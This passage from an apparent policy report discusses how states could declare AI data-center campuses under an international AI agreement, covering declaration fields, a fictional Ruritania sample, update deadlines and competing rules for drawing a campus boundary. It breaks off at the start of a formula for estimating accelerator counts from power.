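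The declaration should also explain how the operator uses the campus's generators. At Abilene, according to the project tracker Cleanview, turbines may be the main supply for training at first and become a backup once the full grid connection is ready. That change need not be visible on the ground. Most campuses also have rows of diesel generators for emergencies. Operators often buy enough of these to run the whole data center, but Epoch AI finds that this is becoming less common at the largest sites, so backup capacity can be well below the real load.

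Batteries power the servers for the short time before generators start. Their entry needs to give both power and stored energy, because a 100 MW battery that stores 50 MWh is empty after half an hour at full output. Such a battery does not increase the amount of computing that a campus can sustain.

Some of a campus's generating equipment may be miles away. The neighboring campus, Colossus 2, gets electricity from a former Duke Energy plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* describes seven turbines there with about 245 MW of capacity, 6 miles from the data center. Cleanview reports that medium-voltage lines carry the power to the campus. Whether or not such a plant counts as part of the campus, the declaration needs to show where its line arrives, because otherwise the declared power sources will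 not account for all the power the buildings use.

### Cooling plant and network buildings

Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which cooling equipment has to remove. Chillers are box-shaped units that cool the water or refrigerant circulating through the halls. Cooling towers, which have much larger fans, release heat into the air. Colossus 1 has both. At many campuses this equipment stands outdoors or on the roof, where it is visible in satellite images.

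An entry for cooling equipment should give the type and number of units, the heat they can remove, and the halls they serve. The type matters because equipment that looks similar can have very different capacities. When Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin for cooling towers, its model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too high for a building of that size. Other buildings show very little from outside, such as a standard Amazon data center, which has no obvious fans but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium accelerators.

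Network buildings are small and plain and may contain no accelerators, but they matter because cables can join separate groups of accelerators into one machine. MIRI's draft counts accelerators as one cluster if they are in the same place, work on a task together, or are in separate servers with more than 25 gigabits per second of total bandwidth between them. With the AI methods of 2025, training needed much higher bandwidth than running a finished model, so the draft would let the technical body restrict connections to tell the two apart.

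The entry for a network building would name the halls it connects and give the capacity of the links, including those that leave the campus. If two neighboring data halls are each below some limit on training but a thick bundle of fiber joins them, the limit applies to the pair, and a map of the buildings would not show the connection.

### Warehouses, repair shops, offices and older halls

Accelerators are stored in a warehouse after delivery, and some come back from the hall broken. A warehouse can therefore hold a lot of computing capacity without using any. MIRI's draft treats broken and surplus accelerators as working ones until officials certify their destruction, so a repair shop with 17 broken H100s would be over the limit. The strictness is useful because a "broken" accelerator may only need a new part, and an operator could easily remove working ones from a register by writing them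 off.

The entry for a warehouse or repair shop should give the largest number of accelerators it normally holds, with a reference to the chip register. It should also give the power supply, because a warehouse can become a data hall. In Southaven, xAI bought a warehouse of about 75,000 square meters and set about converting it, according to Converge Digest. The building would still have needed electricity and cooling, so a new 200 MW connection is a reason to ask about a warehouse even if its declared use is still storage.

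Most offices are harmless, but three ordinary servers with eight H100s each would fit in a back room and exceed the 16-chip limit. That risk doesn't justify inspecting every office on a campus. Declaring the power of any server room takes only a line, and it makes undeclared servers much harder for the operator to explain if they are found later.

With older halls, the main difficulty is working out who is using what. Colossus 1's H100s, H200s and newer B200s belong to the company Epoch AI now calls SpaceXAI, but in May 2026 the AI company Anthropic signed an agreement to use all of the site's computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists three users for the newer campus. At Abilene, Oracle owns the accelerators, OpenAI uses them and Crusoe is responsible for the buildings, so "owner" could mean any of the three. The entry for a leased hall should therefore name the owner of the building,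 the owner of the accelerators and the user separately.

A neighboring company can also become a tenant, so one campus may end up with two competing AI companies. OpenAI and Oracle dropped plans for six buildings at Abilene, and Microsoft then arranged with Crusoe to lease those sites, with 700 MW of capacity, according to a public list of AI data centers kept by Lockwood.

### A sample declaration for the Westmoor campus

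Suppose that Ruritania joins an AI agreement and has to declare a campus called Westmoor. A company named Westmoor Compute runs the campus, which has eight data halls with 100 MW of IT power each. The local utility owns the substation, and another company owns a gas plant 3 kilometers away. Westmoor Compute has leased its first data hall, an older building with 16 MW of IT power, to a firm called Calder Analytics.

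The table below shows what the declaration might look like as of 31 December 2027. The declaration itself would have a separate entry for each building, as in the nuclear form, but the table groups identical buildings.

| Entry | Building | Size | Use and contents | Added information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | H1–H6 | One floor, 45,000 m² each | Data halls, four server rooms each; accelerators in chip register | 100 MW IT power each; user: Orrery AI |
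| 7–8 | H7–H8 | One floor, 45,000 m² each | Data halls, four server rooms each; accelerators in chip register | 100 MW IT power each; users: various cloud customers |
| 9–10 | C1–C2 | Outdoors, 20,000 m² each | Air-cooled chillers; C1 serves H1–H4 and C2 serves H5–H8 | Can remove 460 MW of heat each |
| 11 | N1 | One floor, 600 m² | Network building (managed access) | Connects H1–H8; two fiber routes leave the campus |
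| 12 | E1 | Outdoors, 30,000 m² | Substation and switchyard | 800 MW from the grid; owner: Ruritania Grid |
| 13 | E2 | Outdoors, 15,000 m² | Backup diesel generators and batteries | Generators 250 MW; batteries 100 MW for 30 minutes |
| 14 | W1 | One floor, 12,000 m² | Warehouse and repair shop; up to 3,000 spare or broken accelerators | 2 MW power supply; no servers in use |
| 15 | A1 | Three floors, 5,000 m² | Offices, security and cafeteria (managed access) | Server room, 20 kilowatts |
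| 16 | L1 | One floor, 7,000 m² | Former data hall; tenant runs engineering simulations | 16 MW IT power; own chillers, 19 MW; user: Calder Analytics; no link to N1 |
| 17 | G1 | 3 km from the campus | Gas power plant, main supply | 300 MW; direct line to E1; owner: Fenland Energy |

Ruritania lists the gas plant for information, without accepting that it is part of the site.

Westmoor has a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.25, so the campus needs 1.25 times its IT power. The eight halls therefore need 1,000 MW at full load. If the same ratio holds for the old hall, it needs another 20 MW. The substation can supply 800 MW from the grid and the gas plant 300 MW, which leaves 80 MW to spare.

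If Ruritania had left out the gas plant, its declaration would have described a campus that needs 1,020 MW but can get only 800 MW, and an analyst would easily notice the shortfall. The nuclear form doesn't allow this kind of check. A dishonest state can invent figures that add up, but it has to invent several at once, and others, such as the utility, know some of the real ones.

Entry 16 is the weakest. Calder describes its own work as "engineering simulations", which can run on accelerators. On Koopmanschap and Barten's rough figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents for 10 MW, L1 could hold about 16,000, a thousand times the limit in MIRI's draft. The contents are not apparent from the declared use, so under the nuclear rule Ruritania should have listed them. The inspecting body would be entitled to ask what kind of chips Calder has.

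### Is the extra information worth asking for?

The last column of the Westmoor table includes items that are not on the nuclear form. The most important of these are IT power, cooling capacity, network links and tenants. Companies will object to each for somewhat different reasons.

IT power has the strongest case for inclusion because it is the closest thing to a measure of what a data hall can do, and outsiders have trouble determining it. Epoch AI had six sources on total power per building at Abilene, and their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW. It would be hard to take seriously a company's claim that the computing capacity of one of the biggest campuses is a trade secret. On an earnings call in September 2026, an Oracle executive told investors that six of the eight buildings at Abilene, with 618 MW, had been handed over to the customer. Epoch AI already publishes an IT power figure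 for all 96 data centers it covers.

The case for withholding exact figures is stronger for smaller, more secretive sites. An intelligence agency may run a data center whose size alone would be useful information to a rival. MIRI's draft allows different verification methods for sensitive facilities, with fewer foreign inspectors and more automatic monitoring. A similar rule for declarations could let a state give a range instead of an exact figure. But ranges would make calculations based on the declarations less precise, and states would probably label a great many data centers sensitive in order to use them.

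A hall might have a design capacity of 100 MW, installed servers that can draw 60 MW and an actual load of 45 MW. According to Epoch AI, data centers use on average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity. The agreement would also have to specify which power figure operators declare, or they could choose the smallest.

Cooling capacity is mainly useful as a check on IT power, because an operator who understates the size of a hall still has to remove the heat. However, a chiller's rating depends on how hard it runs, and Epoch AI finds that the true capacity can be between half and twice what its model predicts from the equipment. A declared figure would help most at sites like Amazon's, where little of the cooling equipment is visible, and adds less where the units are visible and correctly identified.

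The objection to this field is physical security. Satellite images already show where the chillers and substation are, but the declaration would add which halls an attacker could shut down by destroying each one. In MIRI's proposal, one advantage of gathering accelerators in a few places is that other states could disable them if the host broke the agreement. That is unlikely to reassure a host government, which might accept the field only if the declaration stays confidential, as the START I site diagrams did. Even then, the states that receive the declaration include the ones the host worries about.

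Network links are the hardest of the four. There is a strong case for declaring them, because the limit in MIRI's draft depends partly on how accelerators are connected. But a full network plan could show a competitor how the company trains its models and help a hacker steal one of them. It would also go out of date quickly, because engineers can reroute traffic without moving a cable. A sensible compromise would be to declare only which buildings are connected and the maximum capacity between them. The operator could keep the detailed plan on the campus and show it to inspectors there. In the sample, Ruritania doesn't give the capacity, which an inspecting body should probably require.

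The nuclear form has no field for tenants either, and the omission would be worse for data centers. If an AI agreement limits what particular companies may train, the inspecting body has to know where those companies rent their accelerators. Agreements to rent computing capacity are often secret, and satellite images don't reveal them. Epoch AI can name a user for 71 of its 96 sites and is not confident of every name.

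Companies will object that customers expect confidentiality. In a cloud data center the customers may also change by the hour, so nobody could declare them all. The duty to declare could cover only customers that rent a whole hall, or more than some number of accelerators for longer than, say, a month. Under this rule, Westmoor's declaration would name Orrery AI and Calder Analytics and list the customers in H7 and H8 as "various". A company that wanted to stay out of the declaration would then have a reason to rent through several small firms, so the operator would have to treat customers under common control as one.

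Floor plans may be less secret than operators suggest. The air permit application for the first two buildings at Abilene, Texas, is public and contains blueprints. Companies that object to giving information to an inspecting body should first check whether they have already disclosed it in a public filing like this one.

### How quickly the entries would go out of date

The nuclear calendar, with a year-end description due by 15 May, would work badly for a campus under construction. The table applies this calendar to Abilene. It uses Epoch AI's dates and assumes the government always files on the deadline.

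| Date | Buildings operating | Actual IT power | IT power in the latest annual declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 0 |
| 24 December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 0 |
| 23 May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 206 MW |
| 10 September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 206 MW |
| 1 November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 206 MW |

Some of these dates are estimates. Epoch AI estimated 1 November for the last two buildings because an earlier one had taken about seven months from a similar stage. An error of a few weeks would make little difference. The first building would still have run for more than seven months before any declaration showed it operating. From November 2026 until the following May, the latest declaration would give a quarter of the true figure. An honest government would have listed some of the other buildings as under construction, so the inspecting body would know they existed, but the declaration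 would not show that they were full of accelerators.

An update every 90 days, as in MIRI's draft, is much better but still slow for a campus like this. If the United States had sent one on 9 September 2026, the next would have been due on 8 December. Four buildings with 412 MW, half the campus, started up between those dates. The 14 days' notice for moving accelerators would partly make up for the delay, because the technical body would at least know that a very large delivery was on its way to Abilene.

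It would make more sense to require updates when certain events happen than on fixed dates, as the IAEA already does for changes to reactors and fuel plants. For a data hall, the state could send a first entry when the company decides to build, and update it when the roof is finished, when the power comes on and when a large tenant arrives or leaves. Epoch AI assumes by default that a hall starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. On that assumption, an update when the roof is finished would give inspectors about five months to prepare.

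The roof is not a useful signal if the building already has one. The Southaven warehouse is an example, and so is the old Foxconn plant in Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI plans a data center of up to about 0.3 gigawatts. Epoch AI points out that the plant already has a substation. Conversions can also be fast. Cleanview reports that Colossus 1 started up in September 2024, four months after the first mobile generators arrived. For an existing building, the state should report when somebody orders a large power connection or starts to install cooling.

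Early entries will often be wrong, usually for innocent reasons. In October 2024 the developer Khazna announced a 100 MW data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, that would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete. FAS checked satellite images and found that the foundations were still unfinished on 3 April and the steel was only nearing completion around August. By then Khazna had moved the end of the first phase to December 2026.

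A declaration of a future data hall should separate the plan from what already exists at the site, and the state should be required to be accurate only about what exists. Otherwise every late delivery of steel would make the declaration look false, and governments would put off declaring anything until the building was running.

A change of tenant needs its own deadline because it may leave no visible sign. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of Colossus 1. Under the nuclear calendar, the United States could have waited until 15 May 2027 to declare this. During that year, the declaration could have named the wrong company even if its entries for the building, chillers and substations were all accurate. The operator knows the contract date, so it could easily meet a 30-day limit, which the IAEA already uses for changes at small users of nuclear material. The annual May deadline is soon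 enough for entries such as the Westmoor cafeteria's.

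## Where the boundary of an AI campus could run

Ruritania's declaration lists a gas plant 3 kilometers from Westmoor, but Ruritania does not accept that the plant is part of the site. No existing rule would settle the question. The AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare do not describe the buildings on a campus or define its boundary. The candidate rules that this section applies to Westmoor are therefore analysis, and nobody has proposed them.

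Copying Article 18.b would not be enough to define the boundary of an AI campus, because the article starts from the area a state has already marked out in its design information for a nuclear facility. No inspecting body has such information for data centers.

Suppose that one fence surrounds everything in Westmoor's declaration except the gas plant. Three places that are not in the declaration help to tell the rules apart:

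- a bank's 5 MW data center, 150 meters outside the fence, which gets its power through Westmoor's substation;
- a public hydroelectric dam 60 kilometers away, which feeds the regional grid;
- Eastmoor, a campus 900 kilometers away, where Orrery AI also rents halls and to which it has leased a fiber route from Westmoor.

| Rule | Part of the site | Left out | Added from outside the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
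| Fence | Entries 1–16 | Gas plant | Nothing |
| Owned by Westmoor Compute | Entries 1–11 and 13–16 | Substation, gas plant | Any other property the company owns |
| Nearby, and provides or uses essential services | Entries 1–16, perhaps the gas plant | Perhaps the gas plant | The bank |
| Shared power | Entries 1–17 | Nothing | The bank, and the dam unless only private lines count |
| Shared cooling | Two sites: H1–H4 with C1, and H5–H8 with C2 | Everything else | Nothing |
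| Data link above 25 gigabits per second | H1–H8 and the network building | Everything else | Eastmoor |
| A line drawn by the state, with nearby exclusions explained | Entries 1–16, if Ruritania follows the fence | Gas plant and bank, each with an explanation | Nothing |

### How an operator could get around each rule

A fence is easy to see on a satellite image, and it includes little that doesn't belong. Ruritania would need only a line each to describe the cafeteria and Calder's old hall. But Westmoor Compute could keep its ninth hall outside the boundary by building it across the road behind a second fence, which would cost very little compared with the hall. The property line is a little harder to manipulate because land sales usually leave a public record, but it would leave out the substation if the utility owns the land under it.

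A boundary based on ownership would be the easiest to evade. Westmoor Compute could sell hall H8 to a friendly company and rent it back the same day without moving a server. A boundary based on control would be better, but control at Westmoor is divided. Westmoor Compute runs the buildings, Orrery AI decides what most of the accelerators do, and the utility can cut off the grid supply.

The rule on essential services gives nearly the right answer. It includes Calder's hall, which has its own chillers but gets its electricity through the substation. It also includes the bank for the same reason, though this serves no purpose. A bigger problem is that an operator can avoid the rule by buying a second set of services. If Calder's hall had its own grid connection, it would share nothing with the rest of the campus, and the rule would exclude it from the site even though it has room for about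 16,000 H100-equivalents. Chillers and diesel generators are ordinary purchases, while a secret plutonium laboratory would find it harder to replace a site's hot cells.

A boundary rule based on shared power needs a limit, or it would include the dam and everyone else on the regional grid. Counting only private lines would solve that. Shared cooling is a poor test by itself, since it would split Westmoor into two 400 MW sites just because it has two banks of chillers.

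If the boundary depended on the data link, the operator could switch off the connection, or hold it at 24 gigabits per second, on the day the declaration is due. The rule would also join most large cloud data centers to one another, because they routinely exchange far more data than that.

If the state draws the boundary and explains what it leaves out, the main risk is a false explanation. Ruritania could describe a hidden hall as "storage, unrelated to the campus", but somebody could at least check that claim.

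### xAI's power plant in Mississippi

In July 2025 MZX Tech, a subsidiary of xAI, bought land in Southaven, Mississippi, for a gas plant to power the Colossus 2 data center in Memphis, Tennessee. The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the turbines, puts the data center a mile away, while Bisnow put it 6 miles away. The figures may have been measured from different points, and a rule based on distance would have to specify the points.

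According to the brief, the plant had 18 turbines by the end of August 2025, 27 by December and 33 by the middle of April 2026. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), which the state regulator and MZX signed in July, lists 69. Their expected outputs add up to about 1,700 MW. MZX agreed to bring in no more temporary turbines and to retire these on a schedule that would leave 58 at the start of December 2026.

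The state has also permitted 41 permanent turbines, which the order describes as the future power source for MZX's "advanced computing facilities". Rozier (2026) reports that these facilities include two data centers just across the state line. xAI also plans a $20 billion data center in Southaven itself, according to News From The States. A rule that grouped buildings by shared power could therefore treat at least three data centers in two US states as one site, while a rule that drew the boundary at the fence would leave out the power plant.

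Neither result is very good. An inspecting body would need to know about the plant to interpret the data centers' power figures, but it has much less reason to inspect a turbine yard at two hours' notice than a data hall. It would probably be enough for the declaration to list the plant and the data centers it supplies.

The lawsuit is about whether the turbines needed air permits. In July 2025 Mississippi's regulator told xAI that they did not, because they sat on trailers and each would stay less than twelve months. The NAACP sued in April 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* that a federal judge refused on 30 October to dismiss the case and ruled that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources". Eleven days earlier, the same court had rejected a Justice Department attempt to end the case.

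The court does not need to decide whether the power plant and the data center are a single source of pollution. A plant generally counts as "major" and faces much stricter requirements if it could emit 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year. By the NAACP's figures, 33 turbines could emit about 2,500 tons of nitrogen oxides, which is over the threshold even without the data center's generators.

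Still, the regulator was willing to call one of the smaller turbine models in Southaven mobile, although it is about 30 meters long and weighs more than 90 tonnes. If an AI agreement exempted portable or temporary equipment, operators would have a reason to put generators, chillers and even servers on trailers. The IAEA already asks states to declare temporary buildings, and an AI agreement should do the same.

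Arrangements like the one in Southaven are becoming common. The Environmental Integrity Project's *The Power Behind AI* (2026) counts 74 planned gas plants in the United States, including three expansions, that would connect directly to data centers.

*New Mexico and El Paso Spent Millions on Climate Plans* (Mendoza-Moyers and Ratje, 2026) describes three new data centers on the border between New Mexico and Texas, which regulators have largely considered separately. New Mexico can set air and noise rules for those on its own side, but not for one a few hundred yards away in Texas. Since both states are in the United States, one government could still declare everything. An international border would be harder. If a campus had its power plant in a neighboring country, each government would have to declare its own part and refer to the other's entry. If the neighbor had not joined the agreement,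 the campus's own government could declare only the power line up to the border.

### Colocation parks

In a colocation building, the landlord provides space, power and cooling, and the customers bring their own servers. Northern Virginia has many of these buildings close together, with different owners, and regulators there have had to decide which of them count as a single plant.

Virginia DEQ's *Data Center Air Permits Guidelines* (2025) describe when the state environmental agency can treat several data centers as one source of air pollution. For data centers with a common owner, the agency measures the distance between their property boundaries. Sites less than an eighth of a mile (about 200 meters) apart are generally considered adjacent and can count as one source. Sites a quarter of a mile (about 400 meters) or more apart are generally not considered adjacent. The agency decides cases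 in between individually.

These numbers are convenient, but the guidelines do not specify whether a chain of adjacent sites counts as one site. For example, one company might own three sites in a line, with 150 meters between neighbors. The two end sites are more than 400 meters apart, but each is adjacent to the middle one. In a dense district, a rule that joined every such chain could produce a site several kilometers long.

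Under the Virginia approach, five buildings with five unrelated owners would be five sources. This makes sense for pollution, since one company can't be responsible for another's generators. In an AI agreement, it could hide the most important fact, which is that the buildings house a single cluster. An AI company might rent a 20 MW hall from each landlord and connect the five with fiber under the street. The declarations would then show five medium-sized sites with one tenant each, rather than a 100 MW cluster.

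A better model for a data-center park is the European nuclear practice, in which one site can include several owners and a single representative collects the building descriptions. The site would also include the building of a hospital or bank with servers in the park, but that building would need only one line in the declaration. Landlords may dislike having to cooperate with competitors, but they could send their entries to the government instead of to each other.

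### Training across distant campuses

In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked its new Fairwater data center in Atlanta, Georgia, to the one it was building in Wisconsin so that they could train the same AI models together. The two sites are roughly 1,000 kilometers apart. They share only an owner and a dedicated fiber network, not a fence, a substation or a chiller.

To see why distance matters so little, suppose Orrery AI is training a trillion-parameter model at Westmoor and Eastmoor. Each campus trains its own copy of the model on different data. From time to time, the campuses exchange their changes to the parameters and average them so that the copies match again. If the changes take two bytes per parameter, each campus has to send 2 terabytes per exchange.

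The 900 kilometers of fiber delay the signal by about 5 milliseconds, which is negligible. The link's capacity and how often the campuses use it matter more. A link of 1 terabit per second would carry the 2 terabytes in 16 seconds, and a link of 25 gigabits per second would take almost 11 minutes. Both links are too slow if Orrery needs an exchange every few seconds, but even the slower one is enough if it needs an exchange only every few hours.

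Engineers have been reducing how often accelerators need to exchange data during training. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that let separate groups of accelerators communicate about 500 times less often and still produce a model of similar quality. They tested it on models far smaller than the largest ones, so the full reduction may not be possible at that scale. Even so, it would be unwise for a treaty to assume that large-scale training needs a high-capacity link between sites.

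It is hard to draw a boundary for two campuses that sometimes operate as one machine. A single boundary around Westmoor and Eastmoor would contain 900 kilometers of farms and towns, while separate boundaries would describe the buildings accurately but wouldn't show when they work together. The arrangement can also change. Orrery could train across both campuses in March, use them separately in June, and rent a third campus abroad in September.

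MIRI's draft treaty partly handles this, because its definition of a cluster includes accelerators that work on a task together, wherever they are. That is a good reason to define the cluster and the site separately. The site would be a place with a fixed boundary that inspectors can walk around. The cluster would be a set of accelerators on one or more sites, and each site's declaration would refer to the others. The IAEA's form already works this way for centrifuge factories, which a state declares separately if they are not near a nuclear facility.

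### What counts as one plant under US air pollution law

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has been arguing about where industrial plants begin and end under the Clean Air Act since 1980. Its rules combine activities into one source if they belong to the same industrial group, are on contiguous or adjacent properties, and are controlled by the same person. Operators usually want smaller sources, because a small source may avoid the strict rules for major ones. Data-center operators would have a similar motive to draw narrow campus boundaries if an AI agreement set a threshold for computing capacity.

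EPA's changing interpretations of "adjacent" are the closest thing to a long trial of functional and geographical rules. *Interpreting "Adjacent" for New Source Review and Title V Source Determinations* (Idsal, 2019), a memo from the head of the agency's air office, recounts them. In 1980 EPA rejected a test of functional connection because it would have "embroiled the agency in numerous, fine-grained analyses", and used the industrial group as a rough substitute.

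EPA soon revived the functional test through its reading of the word "adjacent". In 1981 it decided that two General Motors operations a mile apart were adjacent because they shared a production line and were connected by their own railroad, and it kept deciding cases this way for decades. In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled in *Summit Petroleum* that "adjacent" refers only to physical distance. EPA tried to follow the ruling in the states under that court and keep the old test elsewhere, but another court struck this down for inconsistency. The 2019 memo dropped the functional test and returned to distance alone for every industry except oil and gas.

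EPA treats two oil and gas facilities as adjacent if they are within a quarter of a mile of each other and share equipment. This sets a clear outer limit and excludes unrelated neighbors, but a data center operator could escape a similar rule by avoiding either condition, for example by giving a nearby hall its own chillers.

The test for control has also narrowed. EPA (2018) considered Meadowbrook, a Pennsylvania biogas company that planned to buy all the gas from a neighboring landfill through a pipeline. Under its older approach, EPA might have found common control because each business depended on the other. EPA now asks whether one business has the power to dictate decisions that affect the other's compliance with air pollution rules. Under that test, Meadowbrook and the landfill could be separate sources. Fenland Energy's gas plant would be separate from Westmoor for the same reason,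 even if Westmoor Compute bought all of the plant's electricity.

Critics expected companies to take advantage of the new interpretations. The National Association of Clean Air Agencies (2018) thought the new view of control might influence how companies arrange ownership and operation. The National Tribal Air Association's *Draft Guidance Interpreting Adjacent Fact Sheet* (2018) warned that the distance test would let industries deliberately structure projects as several minor sources. EPA has kept both interpretations, and its page *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers* now refers developers to its Meadowbrook letter and its 2019 memo. When that page appeared, the law firm Gibson Dunn told clients in *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* (2025) that the material shows how to make sure emissions from nearby sites under common control "are not counted together".

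Project Jupiter, an OpenAI and Oracle campus under construction in southern New Mexico, is an example of what the critics had in mind. Its developers applied for permits for two gas power plants, east and west, with 41 turbines in total. The Albuquerque Journal gives their projected emissions of nitrogen oxides as 248.9 and 249.97 tons a year. Both figures are below the 250-ton threshold for a major source, the larger by 27 kilograms, but the plants' combined emissions would be almost twice the threshold.

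Colin Cox, a lawyer at an environmental group, told KANW (2025) that the developers had split one project in two to avoid monitoring. Cox also said in Microgrid Knowledge's *Gas-fired microgrid for Project Jupiter data center campus draws ire of environmentalists* that the developers called the plants separate because their land did not touch. Cox opposes the project, but it is hard to believe that two independent designs both ended up just under the limit by chance.

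No ruling tested the split, because the developers changed the plan. In April they replaced the turbines with a single power system, according to Bowling's *NM Project Jupiter data center developers announce new plans for generating power* (2026). Its timetable was still causing trouble in late October, Searchlight New Mexico reports in *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026).

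Any threshold in an AI agreement could lead to the same behavior. If sites above 100 MW had to accept resident inspectors, developers would have reason to build 99 MW sites separated by strips of land that someone else owns. Virginia partly addresses this problem for projects that grow in stages. When it decides whether a change to a smaller source needs a permit, it can add together increments built within five years. An inspecting body could likewise add up the capacity of neighboring halls, regardless of who owns them, before applying a threshold.

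### Missile bases and chemical plants

The START I treaty had a stricter rule for redrawing a boundary than the Additional Protocol has. The instructions for its site diagrams, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex J. Other Requirements*, required the boundary to enclose at least every structure used for the missiles, bombers or support equipment declared at the base. The diagram also had to show any other structure intended for such items and large enough to hold them, unless its entrance was too small for them.

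A size test works well for missiles, which are hard to fit through an ordinary doorway, but it fails for accelerators because a cupboard can hold more of them than MIRI's limit allows. Power supply is probably the closest equivalent. A building with a 2 MW connection could run something like 2,000 H100-equivalents, however its owner describes it, while one with a 20 kW connection could run only a handful. A power test would put Westmoor's warehouse on the diagram even if it had never held an accelerator.

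If the United States or the Soviet Union redrew a boundary on a START diagram to exclude a structure once shown inside it for this reason, it had to declare what would happen to the structure. The two sides then had to agree on the new boundary and on inspections of the excluded part. Under the Additional Protocol, Ruritania could sell three old uranium laboratories, draw a tighter boundary and attach a voluntary note, but a rule like START's would have required the other side's consent to the new boundary.

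Such a veto is more workable in a two-party treaty on missile bases, where a state has to persuade only one other party and the bases change slowly. Data centers change hands often, and a buyer would not want to wait for an international commission before taking possession. A reasonable rule would let the sale go ahead but count the building as part of the site until the inspecting body agreed to remove it.

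START's rules for new construction were looser. A side that put up a building at a base didn't have to send an updated diagram, because an escort gave inspectors a current one when they arrived. This would suit a campus that adds a hall every few months, but only as a supplement to regular updates, since inspectors would see the new diagram only when they visited.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a plant site as the local integration of one or more plants under one operational control, along with common infrastructure such as offices, repair shops, utilities and warehouses. The definition combines distance, control and shared services. At Westmoor, it would include almost everything inside the fence. Calder's hall would be doubtful because Calder runs it, and the gas plant would almost certainly be excluded.

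For challenge inspections, which a member can request anywhere on another member's territory, the Convention instead lets the accusing state draw the first perimeter. The inspected state has 24 hours from the inspectors' arrival in the country to propose an alternative. The alternative should stay close to the original and must contain all of it, so the inspected state can enlarge the area but cannot cut out a building. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the location, the alternative becomes final.

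That arrangement suits undeclared sites, because choosing the target doesn't depend on the host's own map. Nobody knows how well it would work, since no member had requested a challenge inspection by the end of 2025. It would be a poor way to set the routine boundary of a declared campus, because governments would be unlikely to let a rival draw lines around their data centers every year.

### Distance or function?

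The case for a functional rule is that the agreement is about computing, which can span several fenced sites. If five halls train one model, their combined capacity is what matters, and a rule that treats them as unrelated gives the operator a reason to spread out. Project Jupiter's two power plants were separate on the map, but they were meant to supply a single campus. Under a rule based on distance, someone will also build just beyond whatever limit the negotiators choose, and the next training method may make that limit irrelevant.

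Supporters of a simple line can point to EPA's experience. Its officials spent decades examining railroads, pipelines and contracts to decide what belonged together, and the courts then threw out the approach. EPA could demand documents from companies. An international inspecting body would have less power, and governments could turn any dispute over a cable into a diplomatic incident. It would also depend on the operator to learn what is connected, and an operator with something to hide is the least likely to explain. With a simple line, a hidden hall inside it is part of the site even if no one knows what the hall does.

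I think the arguments favor separate rules for access and for counting computing capacity. Inspectors at the gate need to know right away whether a building is inside the boundary, so the boundary for access should be a line that anyone can find. Analysts adding up computing capacity have time to ask questions, and for them the connections between buildings matter more than the distance.

### A line, explanations and a right to ask

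A combined rule could work as follows. The numbers are only illustrations.

1. The state draws a closed line around each group of data halls. The line follows the fence or the property boundary, whichever is farther out, and the state describes every building inside it.
2. The state explains why it has left out any building within 400 meters of the line that has a power supply above 1 MW.
3. At any distance, the state lists places with a private power line, cooling pipe or dedicated fiber route to the site.
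4. The inspecting body can ask about any other place that it thinks may be connected, as the IAEA can under Article 2.b.(ii), but the state has to reply within 14 days.
5. A building that has been on the site stays there until the inspecting body agrees to remove it.

At Westmoor, the boundary would enclose entries 1–16. Ruritania would have to explain the bank's data center, which would take one sentence. It would list the gas plant because of the private power line, and Eastmoor because of the leased fiber. The dam would not appear anywhere, because it supplies Westmoor only through the public grid. If Westmoor Compute sold the old hall to Calder, the hall would remain on the site for the time being.

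For Colossus 2, the Southaven plant would be on the list of connected places, whether it is 1 mile or 6 miles away. If xAI builds its data center in Southaven, that campus would have its own boundary, and both declarations would refer to the same power plant. The two Fairwater campuses would be separate sites, each listed in the other's declaration. In a colocation park, one boundary could surround several owners' buildings. Most neighbors outside it would be other declared sites, and a reference number would be enough to explain each of those.

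The 1 MW threshold is a compromise. By Koopmanschap and Barten's rough figure, it corresponds to about 1,000 H100-equivalents, some sixty times the limit in MIRI's draft. A lower threshold would in principle be safer, but at 20 kilowatts Ruritania would have to explain every restaurant and car wash near the fence. Even at 1 MW, it would sometimes have to explain a hospital or a factory. The threshold could still miss a small illegal cluster in an ordinary office next door, which the inspecting body would have to find some other way.

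Operators would probably focus on the third item. Westmoor Compute could replace its private fiber with capacity on a public network, and the link to Eastmoor would no longer be listed even if Orrery used it just as heavily. The agreement could count any reserved capacity above a certain size, whoever owns the cable. That would cover many ordinary cloud connections, so it might be better to ask the company that trains the model. Orrery knows which campuses it uses and could report them for each large training run.

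The fourth item deliberately sets a fixed deadline, unlike the nuclear model, which gives the state no set time to answer. Governments may object that they cannot force a private company to reply in two weeks, but this objection is weaker for data centers than it was for a machine shop in 1996, because a state that joins an AI agreement will need legal powers over large computing sites anyway. A neighboring warehouse with no declared accelerators is a harder case, and the state may be able to offer only the electric utility's connection records.

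None of this would help much against an operator that builds a secret hall 10 kilometers away, with its own grid connection and no private link to a declared campus. That hall would be a separate undeclared site, outside any boundary drawn around Westmoor.

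## Checking an AI campus declaration and using it for access

Analysts could test much of Ruritania's declaration for Westmoor before anyone visited the campus. The declaration includes electrical figures that the nuclear form leaves out, which analysts could use to make a rough estimate of the number of accelerators. Most of the accelerators would be in the eight large halls, but the old hall that Westmoor Compute leases to Calder Analytics most needs a visit.

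### From megawatts to accelerators

The count comes from a simple formula:

N = P / (PUE × p)

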